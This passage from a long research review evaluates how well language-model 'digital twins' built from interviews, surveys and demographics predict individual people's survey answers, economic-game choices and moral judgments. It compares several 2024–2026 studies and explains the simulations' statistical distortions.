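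Richer information didn't help. With every choice converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average errors were as follows:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Average choice for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographic simulation | 0.27 |
| Interview only | 0.28 |
| Combined simulation | 0.29 |
| Participants, two weeks later | 0.21 |

The differences among the simulations are not statistically significant, and none is clearly more accurate than guessing the average choice. The 2024 abstract described the agents' performance on personality and experiments as comparable to their performance on the survey, and the paper gave a normalized correlation of 0.66 for the games. That figure again compares choices within each person, so it mostly measures how well a simulation predicts which games draw larger amounts. Within a single game, the between-person correlation is 0.11 for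 both interview-built and combined simulations, 0.04 for demographic simulations and 0.44 for the participants' retest. Interviews therefore contain a little information about who is generous, but far too little to predict anyone's choice.

The agents seem to fall back on the model's default behavior. Given no information about a person, Opus 5.5 sends half the money in the trust game and contributes half in the public goods game. The combined simulation sends 52 percent and contributes 56 percent on average, while the real participants sent 68 percent and contributed 74 percent. The self-reports move the model far from its default only in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, it cooperates every time without information about the player and 98 percent of the time with demographics, but 70 percent of the time in the combined simulation, close to the real 64 percent.

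Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves but not how they act under particular incentives. In a sample of transcripts, no one said how they would play the economic games, and few gave any basis for inferring it. People's choices are also hard to predict from their past choices. A subset of 200 participants repeated only 53 percent of their earlier choices.

### The five experiments

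Participants also took part in five psychology experiments, which the researchers picked from a large replication project run by others. The table gives each effect size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

| Experiment | Real participants | Demographic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a harmful act draw more blame when it is deliberate? | 0.41 | 2.52 | 0.81 |
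| Do people expect to mind losing a bonus less if the procedure was fair? | 0.37 | 5.61 | 2.71 |
| Do people who recall stepping into friends' conflicts rate this as more beneficial than those who recall staying out? | 0.90 | 7.38 | 5.18 |
| Are people readier to harm a stranger for money if they know nothing personal about him? | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| Are typists with more power less willing to offer a client a free sample? | 0.33 | 32.37 | 1.62 |

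The median exaggeration is 8.2 times for demographic simulation and 4.9 times for the combined simulation. The *d* of 32.37 arose because all 513 simulated typists in one condition made the same choice, while only one of 539 in the other condition did. Variance compression causes part of the exaggeration, because *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. If the averages differ by 8 points and the spread is 20, *d* is 0.4, and halving the spread doubles *d* to 0.8. Compression accounts for about 37 percent of the exaggeration in the combined simulation, and the rest comes from averages that are too far apart.

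Researchers use the expected effect size to decide how many people to recruit, so relying on an estimate exaggerated this much would make their study far too small. To detect the real effect in the typist experiment, they would need 145 people per condition, but the combined simulation implies that 8 are enough.

The simulations did better at ranking the effects. The combined simulation's effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones, but with only five experiments, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.22 and 0.99. Ashokkumar's 70 experiments are much better evidence on this point. In the experiment about harming a stranger, the real participants showed no clear effect, and neither did the interview-built or combined simulations. But the demographic simulation produced a significant effect, and the survey simulation produced one in the opposite direction.

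The 2024 version mistakenly reported a correlation of 0.98. The script for the experiment on blame wrongly divided by a standard error, which inflated that experiment's effect about 23-fold for both people and agents. This put one point far from the other four, which can produce a nearly perfect correlation by itself. The corrected correlation for the GPT-4o agents is 0.68. Those agents exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 3.3, compared with 5.2 for the newer interview-built agents with Opus 5.5, so a model that predicts individuals better isn't necessarily better at everything.

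### Eight distortions

Park and colleagues also measured eight ways that simulations misrepresent the group as a whole, most of which earlier critics had identified. They calculated how much of each distortion disappears when the model receives interviews and survey answers instead of demographics.

| Distortion | What goes wrong | Demographic | Combined | Real people | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
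| Mean bias | The average answer is off, here in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression | Answers are less spread out than real ones | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distributional distance | Answers sit on the wrong options, here by the average number of steps they would have to move | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-constraint | One answer predicts another too well | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
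| Dimensionality collapse | A single underlying scale explains too much of the variation in answers | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Attitudes follow left–right ideology too closely | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Effect inflation | Experimental effects are too large | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Choices in games lean too far toward the player's own profit | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

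Interviews reduce the distortions by a median of 53.5 percent but eliminate none of them. Over-constraint, dimensionality collapse and ideological sorting are all ways in which simulated people are too consistent. A real conservative may favor legal marijuana, and a real liberal may own guns. Without interviews, the model produces too few such people, and adding interviews restores many of them.

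Any method that makes a best guess for each person would produce some of this compression, because rarer answers drop out. The conventional classifier's answers have 0.85 times the real spread, close to the combined simulation's 0.87. The over-constraint comes partly from the language model, because correlations between answers are 1.74 times as strong as the real ones in the combined simulation, compared with 1.45 times in the classifier.

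"Hyper-rationality" is a questionable name for the agents' behavior in the games. The measure counts only departures toward the choice that earns the player the most, and most of the total comes from small contributions to the public pot. In the trust game, recipients returned almost half of the tripled money, so sending everything would have been the most profitable choice, but the agents sent less than people did. If departures in either direction count, the combined simulation removes 42 percent of the distortion, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the prisoner's dilemma.

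The percentages also depend on how large the error is to begin with. With GPT-4o, demographic simulation had 0.94 times the real spread and combined simulation had 0.91, so there was almost no compression for richer data to remove. The fine-tuned model removes a median of 69 percent of the error, more than the combined simulation. It removes all the inflation of the median experimental effect, but it was trained on other participants' responses to the same experiments and missed one of the five effects completely.

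The researchers also tested whether agents resemble the people they represent or just the model's idea of a typical respondent. For 200 participants, they compared the agents' answers with those the model gave when it had no personal information. Demographic simulations matched this generic respondent on 75 percent of answers and the real person on 61 percent. Simulations that combined interviews and survey answers matched the generic respondent on 64 percent and the real person on 73 percent. This is probably the clearest evidence that interviews and survey answers make a simulation resemble an individual rather than a type.

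The public General Social Survey of 2022 matches the participants' overall results more closely than the combined simulation does, even though it questioned entirely different people. On 132 questions, about 11 percent of the simulation's answers would have to move to another option to match those results, compared with 7 percent of the survey's. The survey is therefore the better source for a national percentage on a question it has already asked. The simulation is better at predicting how each participant answers. It was right 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 56.3 percent for predicting the survey's most common response for everyone.

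### How much weight the results can bear

Park and colleagues preregistered the study on June 5, 2024, as data collection began. They filed a public plan of their hypotheses and analyses, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis looks best afterward. They predicted that interview-built agents would beat random guessing, demographic simulations and simulations based on a short self-description. This held for the General Social Survey and for the average error on the Big Five, but not for the games. They also preregistered the comparison of experimental effects.

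The plan did not include the combined simulation, which supplies the most impressive figures, or the survey simulation, the fine-tuning and the measures of distortion. Two of the departures from the plan make the agents look worse. Dropping the 27 overlapping questions lowered the interview agents' accuracy from 72.4 to 69.4 percent, and the planned measure was normalized accuracy, which gives higher scores.

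In a test on 50 participants, agents built with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol matched 70 percent of individual survey answers, the same as agents built with Opus 5.5, so the result does not depend on one company's model. Making Opus 5.5 reason for longer barely changed its accuracy, which suggests that accuracy is limited more by the information the model has about the person than by how long it reasons about each question.

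Several of the researchers have money at stake. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, and Robb Willer owns shares in it. Another coauthor, Jonne Kamphorst, cofounded Prior Foundry, which simulates populations. The researchers designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company existed, but they made the revisions afterward, including the change of model and the analysis of distortions. Participants' consent allows only academic use of the data. Despite these interests, the revised version corrects errors that had favored the agents and prominently reports their failure in the games. Its code is public, and other academics can apply for the survey responses and the simulations' answers to check the scoring, but the interviews remain private.

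## Do independent tests on new questions find the same accuracy?

Park and colleagues tested their agents mainly on the General Social Survey, whose questions are old and often closely related. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mostly at Columbia University, gave digital twins a harder task, using many questions that had never appeared in a published study. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, they found that hundreds of facts about a person made a twin hardly more accurate than a few demographic ones did.

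### The Columbia mega-study

The twins are based on Twin-2K-500, a dataset that several members of the same team released in 2025. Its 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions over four sessions, taking 145 minutes on average. Of these questions, 279 come from personality tests, 85 measure cognitive abilities, 48 come from classic experiments on biases in judgment, 40 concern prices, 34 measure economic preferences and 14 are demographic. To build a twin, the researchers put all of one person's answers into the prompt, about 128,000 characters.

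Between April and June 2025 they invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part, most in several studies. The 23 coauthors each brought questions from their own field, so the subjects include hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods, misinformation and income redistribution. The team preregistered 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share a particular article, along with the basic measures of performance. They did not predict how well the twins would do, and their analysis of what goes wrong is exploratory.

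Their measure of accuracy gives credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ range of the scale)

If the nurse in Ohio chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Park and colleagues' scoring for the General Social Survey would count the twin's answer as wrong.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Between-person correlation |
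|---|---|---|
| None; random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, because a random point on a scale is often fairly near the right one. The full twins score 0.014 higher than the model with no personal information, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. They score 0.002 higher than demographic simulations, a difference that is not statistically significant.

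The between-person correlations look somewhat better, since here the 500 answers clearly improve on demographics. The full twins' correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins nearly always contained some information about who differs from whom. But 0.197 is low. Peng and colleagues compare it with the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model scores 0.080 even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

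### Better rankings without better answers

Personal data can improve the correlation while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. The sharpest contrast in the mega-study came from a question about how strongly participants felt a lack of control. Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the between-person correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

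Peng and colleagues explain this with two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation gives both a 3, which is one point off for each person and doesn't show the difference between them. The full twins answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off for each person but correctly places the second two points above the first.

In this example, the full twins are useful for ranking people by how in control they feel, but they are no better than the demographic simulation for estimating how in control people actually feel. For the tenant question, the same twins might identify the people most inclined to disclose the inspection report but give a badly wrong estimate of how many would.

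### Five distortions

"Funhouse mirrors" refers to five ways the twins misrepresented people. One is *insufficient individuation*, meaning the twins differ too little from one another and from the model's default. Their answers varied less than the real people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With all scales converted to 0–1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal information, and by 0.252 from the answer of the person it represented. The main point of the news release reproduced in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* is that twins perform more like a generic persona than like the humans they represent.

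The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because an ideal method would also fail it on these questions. Suppose a method makes the best predictions that its information allows, and they correlate at *r* with the real answers. In standard deviations of the real answers, its predictions will typically lie

- *r* away from the average answer, and
- √(1 − *r*²) away from the person's own answer.

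With *r* = 0.2, an ideal prediction is 0.20 from the average and 0.98 from the person. It is closer to the person only if *r* is above 0.71. So if the generic answer is anywhere near the average, the result mostly follows from the low correlation. But the twins' predictions were not ideal. Their average answer to a question was off by 0.35 standard deviations, which the unpredictability of individuals does not explain.

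*Stereotyping* means relying too much on demographics. The full twins' answers were closer to those of demographic simulations (0.132) than to the generic answers or the real ones. Some of this closeness is unavoidable because the full record includes the same 14 demographic facts. A study of hidden fees provides a better example. Liberal participants favored regulation more than conservatives did, but their twins' answers overstated this support.

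Peng and colleagues use *representation bias* to mean that the twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The twins therefore do worst at representing the people whose views are hardest to guess from a general knowledge of American opinion.

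The *ideological biases* include an optimistic view of people. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted (close to the question the nurse answered), and they were more willing to pay taxes for other people's health care. They also favored technology. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, and gave creative ideas lower ratings when the ideas were labeled as human-made. This second bias is a particular concern when twins are used to judge AI systems, because the model would be evaluating systems like itself.

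*Hyper-rationality* covers both knowing too much and reasoning too well. On factual questions about fees, the twins knew far more than the participants. Their behavior also depended on how well known an experiment was. A default effect occurs when people stick with whichever option is already selected. In a well-known experiment on organ donation, the twins showed a strong default effect, but the participants showed none. In a less familiar one on green energy, the participants showed the effect and the twins did not. The twins apparently reproduced published findings about people rather than the behavior of these participants.

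*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* found similar errors when it ran other models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, roughly 45 percent of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins did, depending on which of five models was used. An arbitrary number mentioned beforehand usually sways people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but most of the twins gave the correct number, 54. Most models reproduced between 5 and 7 of 16 known effects, but DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

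The twins' correlations in the mega-study also varied by subject. They were higher for questions about cognition, personality and people's dealings with technology than for questions about politics or questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. Value judgments about what an AI model should do can easily involve both politics and social acceptability.

### The reply from Park and colleagues

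In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues ran several of these tests on their own participants. The demographic simulations did not beat the generic answer, as expected from the mega-study, but the combined simulations did. They agreed with the person 73 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the generic answer.

They also checked for stereotyping by comparing how often a simulation agreed with its person and how often it agreed with a simpler simulation given only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations built from a short paragraph participants had written about themselves agreed with the simpler simulation 15.6 points more often than with the person. The combined simulations agreed more often with the person, but only by 3.6 points.

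Combined simulation also had less representation bias than demographic simulation across education and income groups. The accuracy gap, which is the difference between the best-predicted and worst-predicted group, fell from 6.9 points to 2.7 between education groups and from 3.7 to 2.6 between income groups, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. Participants' own test-retest agreement differed by 3.5 points across education groups and 3.9 across income groups, so some of the apparent bias against a group may reflect less repeatable answers from its members. The combined simulations showed almost no liberal or conservative slant, but they were no less hyper-rational in economic games.

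This is good evidence that the distortions can be avoided. It does not show that Peng and colleagues were wrong about their own questions, because Park and colleagues ran the tests on their own data rather than the mega-study's, which anyone can download. The two teams used different people, models, records, questions and scoring. Any of these differences, except perhaps the people, could plausibly explain the disagreement.

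### What explains the disagreement?

The mega-study's main results come from GPT-4.1, which is much older than the Claude Opus 5.5 behind Park and colleagues' revised figures. But Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. The highest correlation they got from any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and with the randomness in its answers set to zero. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to predict human behavior, did worse than GPT.

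Later models have not been much more accurate on the dataset's original tasks either. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, so the best models about matched the 71.7 percent that the dataset's creators obtained. Most between-person correlations on single questions were below 0.30. Park and colleagues' interviews had already added 9.4 points of accuracy with GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1. None of these tests ran Opus 5.5 on the mega-study, so it might do somewhat better there, but the model is unlikely to be the main reason the results differ.

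**The measure.** Scoring by distance makes differences between methods look smaller than scoring by exact matches. The personality and game results of Park and colleagues can be converted to the mega-study's scale, by dividing each average error by the range and subtracting from 1:

| | Random answers | Demographic simulation | Combined simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five personality traits | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
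| Economic games | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Mega-study, for comparison | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 (full twin) |

The results for the economic games are almost identical to those of the mega-study. On personality, a gain of four or five points from personal data remains after the conversion, so a large improvement in the mega-study would also have shown up on this measure.

The correlations also have to be compared carefully, because the high ones in the first version of the interview study were within-person. Between people, the correlations for the interview-built agents were 0.56 for personality and 0.11 for the games. For General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 for combined simulation, but their method adjusts for the coarseness of the answer options, which tends to give higher values. Agents built from the same people's records can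 do much better or somewhat worse than the mega-study's twins, depending on what the researchers ask.

Survey answers predicted responses to the General Social Survey as well as interviews did, so the questionnaire format itself doesn't explain the lower accuracy, even though a life story might seem to reveal more about a person than 279 personality items. The amount of text doesn't explain it either. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, and when they replaced the transcript with a bulleted summary, it was 68.7 percent. The twins in the mega-study did about as well with a summary a tenth as long as the full record.

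The content of the record seems to matter more. The interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored General Social Survey questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. A participant who says she is a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested relevance directly by varying the information used to predict personality. Answers related to the trait did nearly as well on their own as the whole record, while demographics or answers to unrelated tasks did clearly worse. Twin-2K-500 contains a lot about personality and reasoning, but probably little that would help predict whether someone will like a luxury handbag with a digital certificate.

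**The questions.** The most informative evidence comes from a conventional statistical algorithm that uses no language model. Peng and colleagues trained it separately for each outcome, using some participants' full records and their real answers to the question it had to predict for the others. Even when it was trained on 650 participants, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, did as well as the algorithm did when trained on about 180 participants.

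The similar algorithm that Park and colleagues trained on the General Social Survey scored 72.6 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for the modal-answer baseline. An algorithm trained on real answers could therefore improve on the baseline a lot in that study but very little in the mega-study. This suggests that the mega-study's questions and records limited accuracy, rather than a particular weakness of language models. A better model given the same records could not be expected to do much better on those questions.

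Some of the remaining mismatch may come from people answering the same question differently at different times. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* notes that this inconsistency limits how well any twin can match them. The accuracy and correlation in the mega-study compare the twins with one round of answers, so they don't separate people's inconsistency from the twins' errors.

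### Twins built from existing panels

Several studies in 2026 built twins from long-running panels, which are surveys of the same people repeated over time. These surveys weren't designed for building twins, so their data is a fair test of how well twins work when built from ordinary survey answers.

The most favorable result is in *Synthetic Personalities*, by Leonard Kinzinger and Jochen Hartmann of the Technical University of Munich. They drew 183 held-out questions at random from the German Socio-Economic Panel and gave three small open models up to 766 other answers from each of 500 people. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent, scored by exact match for unordered answers and by distance for ordered ones. The best between-person correlation was 0.590, three times the mega-study's. In the one model they tested with and without personal data, the full record raised accuracy by 10.8 points.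 The spread of the answers was 0.88, 0.99 and 1.07 times the real one in the three models, so variance compression was far from universal. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their results are another reason to doubt that the mega-study's problem was a weak model.

But the held-out questions were easier to predict. They were drawn at random from one panel, so many related questions remained in the prompt even after the removal of near-duplicates. Most of them also concern circumstances such as housing, work, income and migration. Attitudes, values and personality make up 3.8 percent of the held-out questions, or about seven. A model can infer a good deal about a person's other circumstances from her rent, household size and job, but it can less easily infer her opinion of a new dilemma.

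Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, ran a stricter test using a Dutch panel called LISS. In one of their two tasks, they predicted people's answers to the panel's regular 2023 questionnaires from background facts and earlier one-off surveys on other topics. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers with no personal information, 50.7 percent with 34 background facts, and 53.1 percent when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers in full. The added history brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one. It barely improved predictions for individuals, especially those who gave rare answers, and the simulated data almost completely failed to reproduce which respondents resemble one another. Accuracy was similar across gender, age and type of household.

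*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations based on seven demographic facts with simulations based on about 175 survey answers, using a European panel of people over 50. Across 15 questions, the share of simulated answers that would have to move to another option to match the real distribution was 42 percent with demographics and 28 percent with survey answers. For predictions of whether people expected to work full-time after age 63, the between-person correlation rose from 0.08 with demographics to 0.28 with survey answers, still well below the 0.44 from a conventional algorithm trained on real answers. On a question about compound interest, the demographic simulations were right almost every time. The simulations with survey answers made slightly more of the mistakes people make, but still far too few to match real people. The study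 is not fully independent of the interview research, since it shares two coauthors with that research. Its other coauthors work for the insurer AXA.

Three of these studies can be set beside the mega-study by asking how much a detailed record adds to demographics:

| Study | Questions to predict | Demographics | Detailed record | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Questions from a survey whose other answers are in the prompt | 60.4% | 72.8% | 12.4 |
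| *Synthetic Personalities* (Qwen 3) | Random questions from the same panel | 70.6% | 76.2% | 5.6 |
| Jia and colleagues (GPT-5.4) | Later questions from different questionnaires | 50.7% | 53.1% | 2.4 |
| Peng and colleagues (GPT-4.1) | New studies on many topics | 74.6% | 74.8% | 0.2 |

The studies score accuracy differently, so only their gains can be compared, and only roughly. The gains appear to shrink as the new questions become less like what is already in a person's record. The panel studies therefore support Park and colleagues' claim that a twin can resemble its person and not just a type of person. They give no reason to expect the same accuracy on questions very different from what is in the record, which are the kind Peng and colleagues tested.

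Interviews might predict answers to unfamiliar questions better than questionnaires do, because people mention things that no survey designer thought to ask about. Testing this would require long interviews with people who then answer questions as varied and new as the mega-study's. The closest test so far is the economic games that the interviewed participants played, where the interviews did not improve accuracy.

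## What happens when the question is a dilemma the person has never considered?

The nurse in Ohio has probably never thought about what an AI model owes a tenant. A researcher can still ask her agent the question, but the language model's training data may contain no similar case, the interview may contain nothing relevant, and the nurse may have no opinion yet.

A "new question" can be unfamiliar to the model, missing from the interview, or new to the person, and these can occur separately. Models' training text covers capital punishment at length, and an interview may never raise it, yet a nurse may have held the same view of it for forty years. Doctors and philosophers have written at length about who should get a scarce kidney, so a model has plenty to draw on, but most people have never had to choose. A better model may cope with an unfamiliar case, and an interviewer can ask about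 a missing subject. But if the nurse has no opinion, there may be nothing yet for the agent simulating her to predict.

### New to the model

A well-known result from 2023 suggested that language models judge moral questions much as people do. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 short scenarios from published psychology papers, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The scale ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), and the model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

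A high correlation is fairly easy to reach when the scenarios range from heroism to cruelty. Suppose the average human ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the scenarios, and the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The correlation is then √(1 − 0.8²/2.5²) ≈ 0.95. Among harder cases, whose average ratings have a standard deviation of only 1 point, errors of the same size give a correlation of √(1 − 0.8²/1²) = 0.60. A decent person might recommend any of the four options in the tenant question, so they resemble the harder cases.

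Dillion and colleagues noted that GPT-3.5 differed from people where intuitions compete, as with killing enemies in war. They also warned that a model can act as "only a single participant" because it collapses many opinions into one. Despite these caveats, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that human subjects are indispensable.

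The scenarios also came from published papers, and the model may have learned how people react to sentences like these without being able to judge a new scenario. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that we should expect this, because models trained on text tend to treat similar wording alike, even when the meaning differs. To test this, they changed a word or two in each of 30 scenarios, altering the meaning but leaving the text nearly the same. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions, and gave both versions to four models.

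| Original → reworded scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording. People's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points between the two versions, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. Although Centaur was trained on human behavior, it did no better than the Llama model it was built from.

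Some of the reworded scenarios are odd. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, somebody closes an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. In a direct reply, *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can say what the human answer to such items is. They wrote 72 new scenarios by changing the harm, the help, the intention or the victim's vulnerability in 72 old ones, and had 727 Americans rate the scenarios for morality and clarity. Four models, the newest of them GPT-5, correlated with the human averages at 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The typical error was only 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that could easily be chance.

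Participants found the rewordings by Schröder and colleagues more confusing than any other group of scenarios, and they disagreed more about them. Across those 30 pairs of original and reworded scenarios, the models' error was 1.08 points higher on the reworded versions. Adjusting for confusion reduced this increase to 0.63 points. Adjusting for participants' disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

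That defense is weaker than it sounds. With only 30 pairs, the plausible range for the last figure runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes the whole original gap. Dillion and colleagues also concede that disagreement partly reflects how contested a scenario is. If so, adjusting for disagreement removes some of what needs to be explained. The scenario about freeing rightfully convicted prisoners also isn't confusing. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, which correlated with people at 0.53 on one set of new scenarios and at least 0.89 on the other, so a better model can't explain the difference. More likely, models handle a new situation well when its wording makes clear what has changed, and badly when it closely resembles a familiar one with a different moral. A developer who wants to know which details of the tenant question matter would write variants of this deceptive kind, with repairs due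 in six hours instead of six weeks, or a company that permits its model to discuss inspection reports. The models that failed on such variants are old by now, and the reply pools its four models' results on these variants, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 did by itself.

A model would be more useful if it could flag predictions that were likely to be wrong, which Dillion and colleagues also asked for. GPT-5 was good at predicting which scenarios would confuse people (a correlation of 0.81) and fairly good at predicting how much their ratings would vary (0.53). But its confidence in its rating had practically no relation to the size of its error (−0.02). The models also made larger errors on scenarios that divided people more. A developer could therefore use GPT-5 to identify contested or badly written dilemmas, but couldn't rely on its confidence to identify errors in its estimates of the average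 judgment.

Opinion polls give a rougher test of novelty. The THESEUS simulation, so accurate on presidential approval, made its worst miss on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training ended. But it also missed by 11.0 points on the federal budget and by 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC, which is an old controversy. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval, according to Verasight, and the simulation failed where they predict less. So its trouble may have less to do with how recent a question is than with whether the answer follows from somebody's politics. (Pew's work on topical questions raises the same problem.)

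Simulations can also go wrong on ordinary subjects. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compares real and simulated answers to nonpolitical questions that pollsters and market researchers had sent in. When asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market, 43 percent of real respondents and 100 percent of simulated ones chose "somewhat important". A quarter of the real respondents said they put away all their devices for an hour every day, but none of the simulated ones did. Across 52 questions, including some on politics, the average error was 14.5 points. The simulated respondents weren't based on interviews, and Verasight has a commercial interest in the result because it sells surveys of real people. Still, the simulation got the degree question wrong even though the internet is full of opinions about college degrees, so plenty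 of training text on a subject doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how people divide over it.

### Outside the interview

An interview can supply what the model doesn't already know about the nurse only if she said something relevant. Park and colleagues say collecting rich self-reports is useful when the data are "in domain for future questions". Their results by subject fit this. Interviews predicted better than survey answers on background and work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers did better on the sections about attitudes. Interviews added nothing for the economic games, which they barely covered.

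Park and colleagues also suggest that open-ended talk may help in new domains. This is possible, since the nurse's account of a landlord who ignored her complaints could give a model a good deal of information about how she sees the tenant's side. But Peng and colleagues' tests of survey-based twins on new questions suggest that a long record may contribute little when it is about a different subject.

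Park and colleagues hypothesize that cutting most of an interview reduces accuracy so little because, once the model has information relevant to what a question measures, further details hardly change its prediction. If so, an interviewer who wants an agent to answer model-behavior questions should spend ten minutes on confidentiality at work, bad advice from machines and when to break a rule, even if that means giving up an hour of life story. None of the studies described here compared the two.

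There is little evidence on whether models can predict one person's moral judgments, as opposed to the average, and most of it is discouraging. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B seven background facts about each of 16,000 people in 32 countries and had it answer 36 questions on family and gender roles as each of them. Its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.28, compared with 0.50 when it estimated the average answer in each country. Even the 0.28 overstates how well it predicted individuals, because the calculation pools all the questions, so the model scores higher just by predicting which statements generally get higher ratings.

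A stricter experiment, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), used data on 132 people who had each decided 40 cases in which two patients need the same kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking and number of dependents. Eight language models saw 20 of a person's decisions and predicted the other 20, so they had directly relevant information about that person. Random guessing would be right half the time.

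| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language models, told nothing about the person | 54–64% |
| Language models, shown 20 of the person's decisions | 51–64% |
| Decision tree fitted to the same 20 decisions | 77% |
| Small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions | 82% |

On average across the eight models, the examples made no difference. Statistical methods could predict a person quite well from 20 decisions, so the examples contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it.

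This is surprising because on the General Social Survey, a language model given a person's other answers did about as well as a statistical classifier. The difference is probably due partly to the form of the task. To learn from the kidney decisions, a model has to work out how much weight a person gives to a dependent child against ten years of age, which is more like fitting an equation than understanding a character. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the most capable of the eight, gained the most from the examples, at almost six points. A current model might do much better, perhaps by fitting the equation itself. But the experiment shows that an interview on the right subject may not be enough if the model can't turn what the person said into a rule for new cases.

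### New to the person

So far the nurse has had an answer, and her agent has had trouble finding it. Experiments that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971 give reason to doubt that people always have one. Participants considered pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a larger prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the other. If people simply looked up how much they valued each bet, their choices and prices would agree. Apparently, people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and on the money when they set a price.

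Findings like this led to the theory of constructed preferences, which holds that people often have no ready-made preference and form one when asked, based on whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The theory applies most to unfamiliar choices that set one value against another, and least to familiar ones. The nurse might choose "disclose" if the tenant question opens with the child's asthma, and "warn" if it opens with the company's instructions. Both answers would be sincere, but neither is in her interview, which took place before she was asked the question.

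Some economists think instead that people have stable preferences and discover them through practice. If they are right, an agent could in principle predict the view the nurse would reach after thinking about enough cases. But if her view depends on how the question is worded, the agent has to predict her reaction to that wording, and its prediction is weak evidence of what she would think of the same case in other words.

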